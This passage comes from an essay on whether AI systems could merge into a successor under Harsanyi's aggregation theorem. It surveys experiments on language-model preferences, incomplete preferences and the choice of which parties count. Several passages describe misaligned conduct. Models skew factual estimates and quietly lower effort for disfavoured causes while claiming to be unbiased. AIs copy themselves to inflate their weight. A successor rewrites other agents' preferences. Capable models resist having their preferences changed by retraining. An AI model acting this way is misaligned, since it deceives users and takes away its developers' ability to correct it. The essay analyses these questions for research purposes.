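The distances between these utilities are inferred from how inconsistently the model chooses. If it always chose the better event, however small the difference, we could infer its ranking but not the distances. Harsanyi's theorem uses distances inferred from choices among lotteries, as in the traveller's example. The most relevant result is therefore whether the two kinds of distance agree.

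To check this, Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries among the options, such as a 50 percent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The gap between the two was smaller in more capable models. The same was true when the model had to work out the probabilities itself, for instance when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election with victories by particular candidates. For these implicit lotteries, the correlation between the gap and capability was about −0.68. The paper describes this as an effect of scale, but it measures scale by the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rather than by its number of parameters.

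Circular preferences also became rarer, falling below 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models' answers matched their highest-utility option a little over 60 percent of the time.

These trends are towards expected utility, but the models still deviated from it. A small average gap can also hide systematic violations. For example, people who violate expected utility in Allais's example may still be close to it in most of their choices.

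### What a forced choice hides

A model that must reply "A" or "B" can't reply that it has no preference, so this method can't detect most gaps in its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues took decisiveness as a sign of completeness, even though the model had to choose.

Their best-known finding was that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries using two answer scales. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, GPT-4o again valued lives in some countries above lives in others. On a five-point scale with a neutral answer, it chose "no preference" in every comparison among the 11 countries.

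"No preference" could mean that the model is indifferent or that it can't rank the options. The usual way to tell is to improve one option slightly. If you are indifferent between saving 100 people in Japan and 100 in France, you should prefer saving 101 in Japan to 100 in France. If you can't rank the first two, one extra life may not help you decide. Only indifference is compatible with the theorem's completeness assumption.

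Such results vary with the prompt, the model and its version, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends them as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence of a stable utility function.

### Do the preferences affect what models do?

The preferences that matter in a merger are those that would guide how a predecessor AI uses its resources. An AI's choices between written options are evidence of these preferences only if it would also act on the preferences those choices show.

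Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models' preferences affected the quality of their work. Utilities fitted to each model's choices predicted 94.4 percent of its other choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. In blind comparisons, judges preferred entries written for outcomes the model had ranked high over entries written for outcomes it had ranked low 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

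The models could have done better work, since the judges preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time when the prompt urged the models to try hard. The models did worse work when it was attached to a harmful cause. The judges preferred that work to work with no cause attached only 40.5 percent of the time.

Models' advice follows their preferences much more closely than their task performance does. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) measured five models' preferences among 72 possible recipients of donations. When a user asked which of two recipients to support, the models' recommendations matched their own rankings almost perfectly, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often to advise on recipients they liked less. But when correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient, only two models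 did significantly better for the ones they preferred, and by less than one percentage point. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, although they had too little data to detect a small one.

Preferences can also bias a model's factual estimates. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The user had promised to give to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models shifted their estimates towards the good cause, and many of them claimed to be unbiased. In an exploratory experiment, models also tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, so Zhou and Ackerman's result doesn't show that preferences never affect effort.

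All of these rewards went to someone other than the model making the choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models choices with direct consequences: each model had to start on the task it chose. When choosing which questions to answer, more capable models had fewer circular preferences (a correlation of −0.67). For professional tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25 and was no longer significant once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured an option because of its position on the page. The models avoided tedious work such as alphabetizing long lists, which is a stable preference but far from a goal that an AI might fight or merge to achieve.

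Two other experiments tested choices under uncertainty, which are closer to what the theorem needs. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), preferences inferred from models' choices among risky actions described their behaviour much better than their stated preferences did. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) offered models investments with different average returns and risks, and found that their preferences were broadly stable and measurable. But further training could precisely set an open model's risk tolerance to a chosen level, so a preference can be stable from one question to the next without being fixed in the theorem's sense.

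A merger needs one utility function per predecessor, but a model's behavior in different situations can suggest different ones. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then used them to predict the models' choices in the last round of several games, when there was nothing left to plan for. The size of the prediction errors varied with the game and the model, and the errors were most consistent for the model's own payoff. Merging two such models would require choosing whether the successor should serve the preferences suggested by their answers or those suggested by their play.

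None of these experiments gave a model lasting control over resources. The trend towards coherence makes it more plausible that future predecessors will resemble expected-utility agents, but it doesn't show what they would prefer.

### Sets of utility functions

A version of the theorem holds without complete preferences. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) represent each agent's preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent finds one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second. If the functions disagree, the agent doesn't rank the two. The agent's preferences still satisfy the other von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, with a slightly stronger version of continuity.

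Suppose the second party in the example with A, B and C is unsure how good C is. Its set contains every utility function that assigns A 0, B 1 and C a value from 0.4 to 0.7. The second party then prefers C to a 30 percent chance of B (otherwise A), and it prefers an 80 percent chance of B to C. But it can't rank C against a 50 percent chance of B.

Danan and colleagues proved that if the successor finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever all its predecessors do, then each of its utility functions is a weighted sum with no negative weights, plus a constant. The sum uses one function from each predecessor's set. (The proof needs a technical condition, which can always be met if finitely many functions are enough to describe each predecessor.)

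With equal weights, A and B each score 1. C scores 0.8 under the second party's lower function and 1.1 under its higher one. A successor with complete preferences could use either function, so it can be more decisive than its predecessors. The predecessors then have to bargain over which function it uses as well as the weights. Alternatively, the successor could keep both functions and leave C unranked against A and B.

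The weights can differ between the successor's utility functions, so a single pair of weights may not describe the successor. In one of Danan and colleagues' examples, one of the successor's utility functions gives the second party a quarter of the weight and another gives it three quarters, and each uses a different function from the second party's set.

Pareto indifference alone allows something stranger. The successor can add one of a party's utility functions and subtract another. Danan and colleagues give an example with four outcomes:

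| Outcome | First party | Second party, function *a* | Second party, function *b* | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| *y* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *z* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *w* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The successor's numbers equal the first party's, plus twice *a*, minus *b*. An ordinary weighted sum would need a function for the second party that assigns 3 to *x*, but the functions in the second party's set assign at most 1 to *x*.

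A successor's preferences can also be less complete than its predecessors'. In the extreme case, it prefers one lottery to another only if all its predecessors do. With the original A, B and C, this successor prefers the fair toss between A and B to C, although it prefers neither A nor B to C. This violates Negative Dominance, an axiom that allows preferring one lottery to another only if some possible result of the first is better than some possible result of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this axiom conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, and proposes giving up independence. The merging parties have little reason to do that here, since both want the toss.

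### A committee with vetoes

A successor that prefers only what all its predecessors prefer works like a committee in which every member has a veto. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the members of such a committee have a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. Their example is about pizza, and we can use three toppings and some made-up utilities to show how the argument works:

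| Topping | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

The committee has a mushroom pizza. A waiter offers to swap it for anchovy, and will then offer to swap the anchovy for pepperoni. The second member vetoes the first swap, and the first member would veto the second. They keep the mushroom pizza, although both prefer pepperoni. They could avoid this by agreeing beforehand to allow both swaps.

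The agreement may need a lottery. Suppose the committee will get only one offer, with an 80 percent chance that it is to swap mushroom for anchovy and a 20 percent chance that it is to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If the members allow both swaps, the first expects to gain 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2, but the second expects to lose 0.2 and so refuses to sign. Suppose instead that they always allow the swap to pepperoni but toss a fair coin to decide whether to allow the swap to anchovy. The first member then expects to gain 1 and the second 0.2, so both sign.

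Once the members toss the coin, the committee has complete preferences among the toppings. Pepperoni comes first either way, and the coin settles the order of the other two. Equal weights on the members' utilities give one of these rankings, and weights of 1 to 4 give the other. So the contract is the same as Slepnev's random draw of weights, and the members merge by signing it.

Elliott Thornley is a philosopher who has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AIs that don't resist being shut down. He replied that agents with such preferences can avoid the loss by using a different decision rule. For example, they could reject any plan that is worse than another available plan and choose freely among the rest. When the waiter offers both swaps in turn, an agent following this rule won't keep mushroom, because it could end up with pepperoni instead. It can finish with either anchovy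 or pepperoni without deciding which is better. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports this reply with formal theorems and rejects Wentworth and Lorell's claim that such agents follow dominated strategies.

Thornley's reply shows that gaps in an agent's preferences need not harm the agent, but it may still behave as if its preferences were complete. If it can randomize, the supporting-line theorem implies that any plan it accepts under this rule maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities. The agent can use different weights in unrelated decisions, but if it makes a single plan for all of them, one set of weights fits that plan, as Stiennon argued. If two merging AIs plan this far ahead, a successor with gaps would behave much like one with a single utility function.

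### Aggregation without expected utility

Predecessors might also violate independence or continuity. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without Expected Utility*, proved an aggregation theorem that requires neither of these axioms, nor completeness. It starts from a single ranking of the prospects that an individual could face, and the same ranking applies to everyone. Three conditions then determine the group's ranking:

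- Only the prospects that each individual faces matter.
- If everyone is certain to fare alike, the group ranks lotteries as an individual would.
- The group is impartial between individuals, even within a lottery.

It follows that the group ranks options as someone would who had an equal chance of being each of its members.

We can apply this to A, B and C if we assume that complete success, complete failure and C are each as good for one party as for the other. Someone with an equal chance of being either party has a 50 percent chance of success under A, B or the toss between them, so these three tie. C is as good as a 40 percent chance of success, so it ranks last. Equal weights give the same ranking, but this argument doesn't use independence.

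The tie means that an impartial group of this kind sees no value in tossing a coin, even if its members reject expected utility. The paperclip and staple AIs would still have to arrange their lottery separately. They would also have to agree on how much success with paperclips equals a given amount of success with staples, because the theorem assumes that common scale. McCarthy and colleagues showed that adding a Pareto condition essentially restores independence. So without expected utility, the parties can keep impartiality, but they generally can't guarantee that the successor will respect everything they agree on.

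### Who is on the list?

These theorems about a fixed set of parties don't cover what happens if someone changes the set. In *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Mennen defended a fixed population because an AI without one would be dynamically inconsistent. Its current version would serve the current population and would disagree with a later version that served a different one.

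Suppose a successor gives equal weight to every agent that exists when it makes a decision. Take the two AIs that divide one unit of resources and value a share at its square root. If the first AI makes one copy of itself, its goal gets twice the weight and its share rises from 50 to 80 percent. With ten instances, including the original, it gets 99 percent. The second AI can respond in the same way, and both then waste resources on copies they don't otherwise need.

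The successor could exploit such a rule too. It could raise its total by creating agents that are delighted with things as they are, or by altering existing agents. Suppose it can satisfy only one of the paperclip AI and the staple AI, for a total of 1. If it rewrites the staple AI to want paperclips, it can satisfy both and raise the total to 2, although the staple AI gets nothing it originally wanted.

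The parties can remove these incentives by recording who they are and what they prefer when they sign the agreement. Copies made afterwards add nothing to the sum, and the successor judges any rewriting of a party's preferences by the original ones. To discourage copying before they sign, the parties could base the weights on something that copying doesn't increase, such as the resources each party contributes.

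In a merger agreement between language models, the record of each model's preferences would matter as much as the list of parties, because developers can change a model's preferences by retraining it. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models were more opposed to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. Such a model would probably insist that the merged AI serve the preferences it held when the agreement was signed. Agents created later would then count only as far as the original parties cared about them.
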